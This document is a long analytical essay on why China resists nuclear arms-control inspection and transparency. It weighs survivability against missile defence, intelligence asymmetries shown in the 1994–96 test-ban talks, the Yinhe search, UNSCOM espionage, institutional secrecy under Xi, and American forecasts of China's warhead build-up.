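Missile defence hurts a small force most because a given number of interceptors can stop the same number of warheads, whatever the size of the original force. A Chinese technical expert makes this point in *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. An American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, so the United States would need only a small number of interceptors to stop the rest.

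In the example, China would need 15 surviving launchers to get five warheads past the defence. It would therefore need 375 launchers before the attack if the attacker had located them all, or about 65 if China had hidden a fifth of them. Missile defence thus gives China a reason both to build more missiles and to hide the ones it has. It also makes it more valuable to hide how many warheads or decoys each missile carries. An inspector who saw the front end of a missile might learn this, which would help the other side design its defence.

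Golden Dome makes it harder for China to calculate how many warheads it needs. The Brookings essay cites Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese analyst, who noted that the United States had for the first time publicly aimed its strategic missile defence at peer or near-peer competitors. Chinese planners don't know how many interceptors they will face in ten years, or how well these will work. This is probably one reason China will not say how many warheads would be enough.

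However, China could also respond by building more missiles and decoys. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) reports that some experts think this is much easier and cheaper than building defences against them. If those experts are right, China could keep its deterrent without much secrecy, provided it was willing to build more.

An attacker with precise conventional weapons could strike some launchers without using nuclear warheads, or strike again at those it had missed. A president might also find a conventional attack easier to order than a nuclear one. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, writes that Beijing worried more about conventional strikes on its nuclear forces after the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and showed interest in placing land-based missiles near China.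 Cruise missiles probably cannot reach the northern silos, so the danger is mainly to bases and tunnels closer to the coast.

Cunningham and Fravel's *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) discussed how such pressures might lead China either to expand its force to keep its existing strategy, or to give up that strategy for a posture such as launch on warning. China has since expanded its force, and the Pentagon thinks it is also moving towards launch on warning.

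### Does the argument still hold for a larger force?

Wu wrote in 2013 that nobody could see China's silos on Google Earth. Since three new silo fields were discovered in 2021, anyone can look up the coordinates of their 320 silos, so China can no longer claim that inspectors would reveal where those silos are.

China has also made progress on three of Wu's four routes to assured retaliation. It has more than twice as many warheads as in 2013. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) cites reports that Chinese submarines have begun continuous patrols. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese work to reduce the risk of false alarms in a force that could launch on warning. Such a force relies less on hiding to survive and more on fast sensors and communications. A country with such a force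 might still refuse inspection, but mainly to protect its radars and command posts.

Greater size and variety help as well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop war games about Taiwan in 2022. According to Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, a larger and more diverse arsenal in those games made China's second-strike capability more survivable and gave the teams playing China more options for limited nuclear threats.

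Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, goes further and doubts that fear for the force's survival is the main reason for China's recent build-up. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and American capabilities have improved mostly gradually since then. Shortly before the silo fields became public, senior Chinese experts still said the country's deterrent was largely credible.

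Zhao accepts that silos may help against a disarming strike, but he considers them an expensive answer to missile defence compared with decoys, manoeuvring missiles or launches from directions that American radars cover badly. He thinks political aims under Xi explain more of the build-up. His evidence weakens survivability as an explanation for why China is building so many missiles, but less so as an explanation for why it hides the ones it has, since a government can build missiles for prestige and still worry about losing them.

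Defenders of secrecy can reply that much of China's nuclear force is still hidden. The standard example of how hard mobile missiles are to find and destroy is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against relying on this example, because American intelligence watches China's nuclear weapons far more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's missiles.

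*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China still relies heavily on mobile launchers and that its force is significantly less survivable in the near term than policymakers might expect. If so, China has good reason to protect information about its tunnels and dispersal sites. This reasoning is less convincing for submarines. An inspector who counted missiles in port would not learn where a submarine patrols, although she might learn something about how to detect it.

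Another reply is that foreigners can see the silos but don't know which ones hold missiles. Suppose 100 of the 320 silos are loaded, roughly the Pentagon's figure. An attacker that knew which silos were loaded could fire two warheads at each, 200 in all, and about four missiles would survive. Without that knowledge, it would have to fire two at every silo, or 640 in all, to get the same result. If it could spare only 200, it would have to choose 100 silos blindly, and about 70 of the 100 missiles would survive.

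A data exchange like New START's would deprive China of a useful secret by showing which silos were loaded. But the secret becomes less useful as China fills the silos, and once all 320 hold missiles, an attacker will no longer have to guess which ones are loaded.

A third reply, which Golden Dome supports, is that a force large enough today may be too small in ten years. Wu writes that China's nuclear establishment still worries about the future survival of its arsenal despite its recent growth. The concern is reasonable, but it applies more directly to limits on China's forces than to inspection. China could disclose how many missiles it has in 2026 even if it worries about having too few in 2036.

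### Totals and locations

Many Chinese scholars say that China cannot safely publish even the total size of its arsenal. According to Wu's chapter in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, they tell Americans that the United States could publish its exact total without weakening its deterrent because its arsenal is so large, but that China would make its small arsenal easier to destroy by doing the same.

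Knowing how many launchers China has helps an attacker only in special circumstances. If an attacker has found 20 launchers and China announces that it has 20, the attacker knows it has found them all. This was a real danger in the 1990s, when China's intercontinental force grew to only about 20 missiles. An expert writing for Brookings calls China's response "quantitative ambiguity" and says it became insufficient as American detection improved. China then turned to mobile missiles on land and at sea.

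A published total would give an attacker very little help against China's current force, because it would contain no coordinates. It might even strengthen deterrence. If American analysts had located 400 launchers and China credibly declared 475, Washington would know that it had missed 75.

Foreigners can already estimate China's warhead total fairly well. Wu himself calls outside estimates accurate enough for policy analysis. In 2013 he used estimates of China's fissile material to rebut claims by an American academic and a Russian general that the country had thousands of warheads. The estimates were 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 640 at 25 kilograms each. He assumed that China held half the material in reserve, which left enough for roughly 200 to 300 warheads.

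Secrecy about the total also works against Beijing's demand for further cuts in other countries' arsenals. In the Carnegie chapter, Wu writes that it has led some foreign scholars to believe that China has many more weapons than it does, and therefore to oppose such cuts in their own countries.

The survivability argument is much stronger for keeping locations secret, especially those of tunnels, dispersal sites, storage depots and loaded silos. China could publish its total number of weapons without revealing any of these. Verifying that total would be harder, because inspectors would have to see where at least some of the weapons were.

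Wu now sees room for change. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) describes a high level of secrecy as part of a weaker power's arms control tradition, which faces new challenges as China's forces grow. In his other 2025 article, he urges Beijing to pay more attention to reassuring rivals. He doubts that Chinese strategists will agree until they believe their forces can survive a first strike, and he asks Washington to help by accepting mutual vulnerability and holding back on new weapons and defences. He notes that American strategists are instead discussing more warheads to aim at China's new silos.

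## The case that inspection favours the side with better intelligence

Wu's argument about survival would hold even if both sides' inspectors learned the same amount, but Chinese officials have also argued that they would not. An inspection adds to what a government already knows, and for decades Washington learned far more about other countries' forces from its satellites and listening posts than China could find out for itself, so equal inspection rights would produce unequal results. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019) quotes a phrase Americans often use to sum up the Chinese view, that transparency is "a tool of the strong to be used against the weak".

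Better intelligence helps a government choose where to send its inspectors. Suppose a state has hidden a banned weapon at one of 100 possible sites, and its rival may visit five. With no other information, the rival has a 5 per cent chance of finding the weapon. If its satellites have already narrowed the search to ten sites, the chance is 50 per cent.

A government with good intelligence can also learn more from an inspection about matters unrelated to the treaty. An inspector who notices a radio mast learns little from it unless colleagues at home already have a partial map of the network. A surprise visit may also prompt the host's officers to call each other, which helps only a state that can intercept the calls.

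### The test-ban negotiations of 1994–1996

The best evidence that Chinese officials took this problem seriously comes from the CTBT negotiations, which began in Geneva in January 1994. According to Medeiros (2001), the American and Chinese positions on verification looked irreconcilable at the start. In *Unfinished Business*, Johnson (2009), who reported on the talks from Geneva as they happened, describes in detail how the two sides reached agreement.

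China accepted that the treaty needed both remote sensors and on-site inspections. Gallagher traces most of China's objections to the gap between the few countries with powerful intelligence services and the majority, China included, that would depend on the treaty's own monitoring system.

China therefore asked for the International Monitoring System to include satellites, which all members would pay for. It also wanted about 60 ground sensors to detect electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion. Chinese experts argued that both were essential for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space, and that satellites could also watch suspect sites on the ground. The images would have been valuable to China, whose own reconnaissance satellites at the time stayed in orbit only a couple of weeks before dropping their film back to earth.

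Only Pakistan supported the satellite proposal. Most delegations thought a dedicated fleet far too expensive, and expected the treaty's organisation to get images from national or commercial satellites when needed. China eventually gave way. In the treaty text published by the test-ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, 2022), members promise only to examine satellite and electromagnetic-pulse monitoring at some later date.

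A separate dispute in Geneva showed that sharing data does not remove the better-equipped side's advantage. The United States wanted the treaty's data centre to turn the stations' readings into a list of events and leave the interpretation to each government, though few could do that work. A group of non-aligned countries asked the centre to do more of the analysis, and Germany broke with Washington to support them. In May 1996 the United States accepted a compromise under which the centre screens the data by agreed criteria and gives governments some technical help.

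### What may trigger an inspection

China and the United States disagreed most over what evidence a government could use to request an inspection. The American delegation wanted to allow any kind of evidence, including secret intelligence. It cited Iraq, whose nuclear programme international inspectors had missed until after the 1991 Gulf War.

China wanted inspection requests to rest only on data from the International Monitoring System. It called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". This worry is reasonable because a government could show other members only the images that supported its suspicion, and most members would have no images of their own to compare. In September 1995 China said it would not accept an inspection triggered by national technical means or by "any other information", a euphemism that other delegations had hoped both sides would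 accept.

Those delegations kept looking for a compromise. Russia would accept national data of the kind the monitoring stations collect, but not intercepted communications or reports from human agents, which it regarded as espionage. France suggested giving international and national data different weights. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, wrote a text that lets governments use national technical means "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Delegates understood these words to exclude spying.

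China lost most of this argument. The rule excluding evidence from spying is also hard to enforce, because a government that learns from an agent of a suspected test can find a satellite picture to support its request for an inspection.

### Thirty votes out of 51

China did better on how requests are approved. The treaty gives that decision to an Executive Council of 51 member states. Negotiators considered a "red light" rule, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, and a "green light" rule, under which it would go ahead only if the Council voted in favour. China, India, Pakistan and Israel all wanted a green light rule requiring a large majority.

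Under Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996, an inspection needed the approval of a simple majority of the Executive Council. The American delegation said it could accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not. He pointed out that the Council would need a two-thirds majority for other matters of substance, and argued that sending inspectors into a country was clearly a matter of substance too. When Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June, Sha said China would be unable to sign.

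| Rule for approving an inspection | Yes votes needed | Members who can block it by voting no or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (Ramaker's drafts) | 26 | 26 |
| Final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| Three fifths (China's fallback) | 31 | 21 |
| Two thirds (China's original demand) | 34 | 18 |

Sha insisted on resolving the matter directly with the United States. After checking that Britain, France and Russia would agree, he offered to come down to three fifths, and the two sides settled on 30 votes. This was the only substantive change to the June text. According to Johnson, the Americans gave way because China had already come a long way towards accepting the treaty, and they did not want it to join India in walking out.

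The number of votes required mattered to China because it feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it. The Council has ten seats for North America and Western Europe, seven for Eastern Europe and nine for Latin America and the Caribbean. Under a simple-majority rule, those 26 members could have approved an inspection of China without any votes from Africa or Asia. Under the final rule, they need four more votes. The three regions would be unlikely to vote as a bloc, because Russia belongs to one of them, but the United States also has allies in China's region, such as Japan and Australia.

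Only yes votes count under any of these rules, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. That helps China, because a government that did not want to offend Beijing could abstain.

### Managed access and other safeguards

The treaty contains several protections against spying. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will answer their question, and a host may protect sensitive installations that have nothing to do with the treaty. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also obliges inspectors "not to interfere in the internal affairs" of the host country.

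The protocol also limits the area that inspectors may search to 1,000 square kilometres. Within it, the host can cover equipment, restrict measurements and bar close access to some sites. Each of these sites may cover up to 4 square kilometres, and together they may cover up to 50, or 5 per cent of the largest permitted search area. That is enough to shield a command post or a warhead store, but probably not to hide all the traces of an underground explosion.

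An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more. Inspectors need a separate vote to drill. The requesting state may send up to three observers, but the host can object to particular people. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay the costs or impose other penalties.

### Where the intelligence argument falls short

China's record in Geneva does not fit the intelligence argument perfectly. A country that mainly wanted equal access to information should have welcomed more shared sensors, yet China opposed some of them. It resisted fitting the monitoring stations with detectors for noble gases, which leak from underground tests, because it thought the detectors were expensive and of doubtful value. When Russia proposed extra stations close to the nuclear powers' main test sites, China objected more strongly than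 anyone, arguing that its own site at Lop Nur was already monitored more closely than the global average. Negotiators got around the objection by moving a station in Kazakhstan nearer to the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit agreement.

China also proposed a very slow timetable for inspections, with up to three days of compulsory consultation followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Its own experts had pointed out that xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can reveal an underground explosion, would disappear after two weeks. The gas has a half-life of about five days, so only about 4 per cent would remain after 24 days. About 40 per cent would remain after a week, the final treaty's deadline for inspectors to arrive. Other evidence, such as radioactive argon and underground cavities, lasts longer. Even so, China's timetable would have made it harder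 to prove violations, as well as to carry out abusive inspections.

Israel's position suggests that a government with sensitive sites may fear inspection even when its rivals do not have better intelligence. Israel was close to the United States and usually followed its lead in the talks, but its position on inspections was much nearer to China's. It wanted ten days of compulsory consultation and a two-thirds vote, because it feared that its neighbours would use the treaty to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona, although their intelligence was no better than its own.

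China may also have raised some of its early objections to gain time. It wanted to keep testing, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says this is why China resisted concluding the talks before 1996. China carried out its last test in July of that year, as the talks were nearing their end. Wanting to keep testing doesn't explain why Sha held out on the vote that summer, when delay could no longer allow many more tests.

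### Why China signed

China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report by the Chinese negotiator Zou Yunhua for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, gives several reasons. The government thought the text was balanced on the whole and the best it could get. It wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and believed it already had an effective nuclear force that it could maintain without tests. It also did not want to stand outside what Zou calls the trend of the modern world.

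China had also won its other main demand, that the treaty enter into force only after all the states capable of testing, including India, Pakistan and Israel, have ratified it. Until they do, nobody can demand an on-site inspection in China under the treaty. Signing therefore committed China to less than the fight over votes might suggest, although it did give up testing.

China also kept working on the inspection rules. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998) describes American and Chinese specialists practising on-site inspections together. The Chinese government (2021) still supported developing the inspection regime along with the monitoring network, "in a comprehensive and balanced manner".

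### The search of the Yinhe

China had a recent grievance when it argued in Geneva against inspections based on national intelligence. In July 1993 a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, left for the Persian Gulf. American officials believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two ingredients of chemical weapons, to Iran, which China denied. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe for weeks, until China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam.

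Saudi officials led the search, with Chinese and American teams present. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in an interview that colleagues had considered the intelligence "solid gold" and that about 23 people from the CIA went to Dammam. The teams opened the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens, according to *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), which presents extracts from the interview. They then searched the rest of the ship's roughly 600 containers.

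The State Department admitted in September that the search had found no evidence of the chemicals, but did not apologise. Some American officials privately insisted that the original intelligence was right and that someone had unloaded or dumped the cargo on the way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* reports that the Chinese shipping company called this "absolutely impossible" and claimed US$12.93 million in damages. Tkacik never found out whether the intelligence was simply wrong or somebody in China had planted it.

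According to Tkacik, Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe from then on whenever Americans came to them with intelligence about weapons sales. He believed Sha Zukang was the official who took the first American inquiry about the chemicals. In Geneva, Sha complained of false American intelligence and accused the United States of giving itself a mandate as a "world police".

The incident supports China's case against letting one country's intelligence start an inspection, because the Americans were confident about what was on board and the search proved them wrong. It is weaker evidence against inspection itself. There is no sign that the Americans used the search to spy on anything else, and it left China better off. China's denials had persuaded few people in Washington, but the inspection forced the State Department to back down in public.

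### UN inspectors in Iraq

The clearest case of spying under cover of inspection comes from Iraq. In 1991 the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it relied on governments for staff, equipment and information. The United States openly lent it a U-2 reconnaissance plane. During surprise visits, inspectors listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, hoping to learn how they moved hidden material.

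In January 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the UN teams. Two months later The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that he had let any government use it for spying.

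It is less certain that the information helped American bombers. The United States and Britain attacked Iraq for four nights in December 1998, and their targets included units that guarded Saddam Hussein. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, has argued that intelligence from the inspections helped planners choose such targets, but the public record doesn't establish how much it contributed.

These disclosures came more than two years after the test-ban talks, so they cannot explain China's position there, but they show that its fear of espionage was realistic. They also confirm that a state with good signals intelligence can learn much more from an inspection than the inspectors see.

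However, Iraq had lost a war and could not choose its terms, while China could bargain for protections in any treaty it joined. The CTBT forbids inspectors to take instructions from any government, and a member can reject named inspectors in advance. These rules would make a repeat of what happened in Iraq harder but not impossible, because governments still propose candidates for the inspection teams, and in Iraq the Americans hid their equipment from the organisation that was supposed to be in charge.

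### China's satellites today

China's intelligence is much better than it was in 1996. The US Space Force said in 2025 that China had more than 500 satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Some carry radar that works at night and through cloud, and one optical satellite watches the western Pacific continuously from a fixed position above the equator.

In practice, China no longer follows the principle it argued for in the test-ban talks, that a state could use national technical means within the scope of its own sovereignty but not outside its jurisdiction. Hundreds of Chinese satellites now pass over other countries every day.

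The United States still has some advantages in intelligence. It has decades of experience tracking submarines, and its allies near China host radars and listening posts. China has nothing comparable around North America. But the locations of American silos are fixed and public, so China can find them with little effort. China can also use satellites to see bombers on American airfields and submarines in port.

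If weak intelligence were China's main reason for resisting verification, one would expect it to have become more willing to accept treaties that both sides could check from a distance. The first American-Soviet nuclear treaties relied on national technical means alone, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The Soviet Union had refused intrusive inspections for years, but by 1972 each side had satellites that could count the other's silos. China could likewise use its satellites to check a limit on silos or large missile submarines.

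So far there is little sign of such a change. China has refused to negotiate limits of any kind even as its satellite fleet has grown, so something other than poor intelligence must be holding it back. But its stated objection is to limits on its forces, which would apply even to a treaty with perfect remote verification, so its refusal is a poor test of whether better intelligence matters. Washington has not offered China a modest treaty that satellites alone could verify, and until it does, nobody can say how much difference the new satellites have made.

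Gallagher finds a consensus among Chinese experts that verification is an "integral part" of arms control treaties, in line with their government's position. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) uses public sources to survey mainstream Chinese thinking and practice. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published the study.

### Could inspection help the side that knows less?

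Whether inspection widens or narrows an intelligence gap depends largely on who chooses the sites and from what list. Good satellites are a great advantage when inspectors are looking for something the host has not declared, as in the example of the 100 sites, but they matter much less when the host must declare every site and inspectors choose among them. Under New START each side received the other's full list, so a government with no satellites could have picked ten bases to inspect as well as a government with hundreds of satellites.

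When two sides exchange honest lists of their missile bases, the side with poorer intelligence learns more, because the other side already knows much of what is on the list it receives. If American analysts have found 90 per cent of China's bases and Chinese analysts have found only half of the equivalent American bases, China would learn more from the exchange. In practice the United States publishes so much about its forces that China would probably learn few new locations. China would learn more from counting the warheads on American missiles, which it cannot do from public sources or from space.

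Governments with excellent intelligence have been nervous about inspection too. In 1984 the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he could accept them, American defence and intelligence agencies began to have doubts, and in 1991 the United States proposed a much weaker system. Johnson notes that officials on both sides worried about giving rivals a chance to spy. China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave the weaker proposal guarded approval.

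China could therefore learn more than the United States from a well-designed inspection treaty and still consider it a bad deal, because Chinese tunnels, unlike American silos, depend on concealment.

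## The critics' case: institutional secrecy and a hidden build-up

China could disclose how many warheads it has and how much plutonium it made forty years ago and still protect its tunnels and storage sites. It keeps those figures secret too, and its critics offer two explanations. Zhao attributes the secrecy to China's institutions and politics, arguing that a small circle in the Communist Party and the army controls nuclear decisions, and that Xi Jinping wants his arsenal to win him a kind of respect that arms control could not provide. US officials and some analysts suspect that China refuses inspection because it is building up its forces and does not want anyone to measure or limit the build-up. Both explanations may be partly right, but they rest on different evidence.

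### Who knows what in Beijing

The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands China's nuclear forces. The Rocket Force, the service that operates the land-based missiles, has a separate base for the central warhead stockpile. Officials who deal with foreigners have less standing. Admiral Dong Jun became defence minister in December 2023 but did not get a seat on the commission. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), his exclusion was unusual and may mean the military's top diplomat now has a smaller role.

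Civilian experts used to have more influence. Zhao writes that the scientists who built China's first weapons could speak directly to its leaders, and that many senior nuclear scientists later argued within China for restraint and arms control, partly because they had met Western colleagues. Mao and Deng also held back the army's nuclear plans. Under Xi, Zhao argues, experts have strong reasons to praise policy and avoid questioning it. When officials discussed building more silos, some senior civilian experts doubted that such a large investment was wise, but the military's view prevailed and those experts eventually stopped voicing their doubts.

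Beijing has also tightened its secrecy rules, and many Chinese nuclear specialists learned about the new silo fields from foreign researchers. State media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later denied that China was significantly expanding its forces and said it had modernised them for "reliability and safety reasons".

This secrecy would make a verification agreement hard to negotiate. Negotiators need to know what their own side has and what inspectors would see. If Chinese diplomats lack that information, they must ask the army, which would have to open its bases to the inspectors. But Zhao has more evidence about experts than about diplomats, so he is partly inferring that the diplomats lack it.

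Secrecy may also protect officers from embarrassment, since foreign inspectors might notice faults that officers had hidden from Beijing. The Pentagon links corruption in military procurement to faulty lids on missile silos. It also reports that General He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained about poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders. He later disappeared from public view. When asked about him at a press conference, officials said they knew nothing, and the transcript omitted the question. Nobody has shown that fear of exposure is a motive for refusing inspection, but it would give the people hosting inspectors a reason to object.

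### What Xi wants from the weapons

Chinese leaders since Mao have valued nuclear weapons partly for the status they bring. Zhao thinks Xi expects more from them. In his view, Xi believes a stronger arsenal will make Washington treat China more carefully in general, including on economic pressure and criticism of Party rule. The Chinese military calls this role "strategic counterbalance". Zhao traces the idea through Xi's instructions:

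- In December 2012 Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors rarely used about it.
- In December 2015 he made it a full military service, the Rocket Force, and told it to improve its counterbalance capabilities.
- In 2016 he described nuclear weapons as a pillar of China's great-power status.
- In March 2021 he ordered the military to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence, a word missing from the published five-year plan.

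If Zhao is right, Xi would gain little from a treaty. Even if Washington proposed equal inspections with perfect safeguards against spying, Xi would still lack the political acceptance he wants. A ceiling on Chinese forces would also limit the forces he hopes will win it. China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan fits this account.

The choice of silos also fits this explanation, because China can build them faster than submarines or bombers. Zhao finds a precedent in 1964, when Mao had to choose between testing China's first nuclear device at once and waiting until his scientists were closer to a usable weapon. Waiting would have been safer, since a test would alert enemies who might attack the programme. Mao tested early because he thought the bomb's main purpose was to "scare people".

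It is less obvious why a government that wanted to impress Washington would deny its build-up. Zhao argues that Beijing hoped to deflect international pressure and gain time, and was confident that American satellites would see the new forces anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both displaying the build-up and denying it count as evidence for the theory.

### How good Zhao's evidence is

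Zhao relies on speeches, Party documents, military textbooks and private conversations, and he has no records of the meetings where Xi and his generals made their decisions. Some of his most important material is second-hand, including Xi's internal remarks of 2012, which he takes from an article by a professor at the missile force's college. Zhao also warns that the Rocket Force's new slogans about fighting and winning wars may only be displays of loyalty. The same could be true of its slogans about counterbalance, which part of his case depends on.

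Zhang, who also works from Chinese-language sources, concludes instead that concern about survival mattered most, though both scholars place important decisions around 2015 and 2016. His account also helps answer one of Zhao's best objections, that China did not build up after earlier American moves on missile defence in 1983 and 2002. In the 1980s, Zhang writes, China sized its force against the Soviet Union and treated the United States almost as an ally. Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary only after 2011. American capabilities that had existed for years could then become much more worrying.

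Another of Zhao's arguments has weakened since 2024. He reasoned that if American weapons had caused the build-up, Beijing would have every reason to say so. The Chinese government came closer to saying so in its November 2025 white paper. Liang notes that it blamed American missile defence and war-fighting capabilities for threats to stability, and listed ways it was improving its own forces. But it still did not openly acknowledge the build-up.

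Zhao is most convincing on the sidelining of experts, because the public reaction to the silos supports what people told him in private. His evidence about Xi's motives is more open to dispute. China was also hiding the size of its arsenal decades before Xi took power, so his rule cannot explain how the secrecy began.

### What outsiders found

The evidence for a build-up is more tangible. China began work on its three northern silo fields in March 2020 without announcing them, and several non-governmental groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, revealed them in 2021. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China had loaded at least some of the silos with missiles, and in December 2025 that it had probably loaded more than 100.

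Outsiders have not been able to confirm the loading. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields, but China may have loaded the missiles when no commercial satellite was photographing the fields. The Pentagon has not published its evidence, so other governments and researchers must trust the Pentagon or do without an answer. Inspectors could settle the question by opening a sample of the silos.

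China has also expanded the plants that make its warheads. Renny Babiarz led a study of satellite images for two research organisations, the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna and VERTIC in London. At Pingtong, in Sichuan province, new fencing has more than doubled the secured area in five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds* (2025). Pingtong is the only Chinese plant that researchers have publicly linked to making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. At Zitong, which probably makes the explosives that compress the pits, builders finished a hall of about 40,000 square metres in 2024. Babiarz's team thinks workers could assemble and handle warhead parts there.

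Babiarz says China could be using the new capacity to make more warheads, but might also be modernising old ones. The Pentagon found that warhead production slowed in 2024 even as the plants grew, so the size of the plants is a poor guide to current output.

China has not tried very hard to hide the silos, which any government with satellites could find. If it is refusing inspection to hide a build-up, it is hiding other facts, such as how many silos hold missiles and how many warheads each missile carries.

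In a 2025 paper for Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, William Alberque makes the broader accusation that China promotes its no-first-use policy whenever it wants to distract attention from its nuclear activities. China announced the policy after its first test in 1964, proposed a treaty in 1994 while it was still testing, and revived the proposal in 2024 during the current build-up. This timing is little evidence of motive, because China could hardly have promised not to use nuclear weapons first before it had any, and it has kept the policy through long periods when its arsenal barely grew.

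### Plutonium and the right to make more

China declared its stocks of civilian plutonium each year to the IAEA, the international nuclear inspection agency, until September 2017, when its last declaration covered stocks at the end of 2016. The declarations were voluntary, so China broke no treaty by stopping. But they covered only civilian material, and publishing them would not have helped anyone locate China's missiles.

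American officials are suspicious because China's civilian programme could soon produce plutonium for weapons. China is building two fast-breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, at Xiapu in Fujian province. The Chinese government says they are for civilian use only. Two former US officials from opposing parties warn in New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* that the reactors could give China another 1,440 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. That would be enough for 360 warheads at 4 kilograms each, the figure Wu Riqiang used in 2013. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 80 warheads.

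The reactors are behind schedule. China planned to start the first in 2023, but in 2025 the Pentagon thought it was probably still being tested, and the second was unfinished. Some experts consider breeders an extremely inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons. China may not need the reactors soon. Kristensen and colleagues think its existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads. It would have to make more material to add another 1,000 by 2035.

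Nobody outside China knows exactly how large those stocks are. In 2013 Wu used an estimate of 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put the military stock at about 2.9 tonnes. China probably made little or no weapons plutonium between those dates, since the Pentagon says it has produced no large quantities since the early 1990s. The difference therefore reflects uncertainty about old production. At 4 kilograms per warhead, it is enough plutonium for 275 warheads, nearly half the current estimated arsenal.

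Alberque points out that China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that has not declared a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. China supports a verifiable treaty banning such production, but negotiations have not begun, so its support does not yet restrict what it can produce, whereas a moratorium would do so at once.

China could reasonably object that a moratorium now would preserve the lead of the United States and Russia, which stopped producing fissile material for weapons only after making far more than China has. But the treaty China supports would also preserve that lead if it covered only future production. China could also argue that a moratorium without inspection is worth little. That would be an odd objection, because China asks other countries to promise no first use, which nobody can inspect either. It also says it observes a moratorium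 on nuclear tests, although Washington suspects it of testing in secret. China most likely treats fissile material differently because it wants to be free to make more.

### American forecasts and their record

The claim that China is building up is well supported, but forecasts of how far it will go are less reliable. US government agencies have been wrong in both directions:

| Year of forecast | What US agencies expected | What happened |
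|---|---|---|
| 1984 | More than 800 warheads possible by 1994 | About 240 as late as 2013 |
| 1999 | More than 460 possible by 2020 | Low 200s in 2020, by the Pentagon's count |
| 2020 | At least double the low 200s within a decade | More than 400 by 2022 |
| 2021 | As many as 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 |
| 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | The Pentagon has not repeated the forecast since |

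Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, worries that American estimates are too low. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. China did outpace the 2020 forecast, but it fell far short of those from 1984 and 1999.

To pass 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, as the Pentagon forecasts, China would have to add nearly 80 a year to the estimated 620 it had in January 2026. By the Pentagon's figures, it added about 80 a year between 2019 and 2024. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended that rate into the future. They consider the forecast feasible, but it depends on how many silos China fills and how many warheads it puts on each missile. China added an estimated 20 or so warheads in 2025, well below the necessary pace,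 though it could speed up again.

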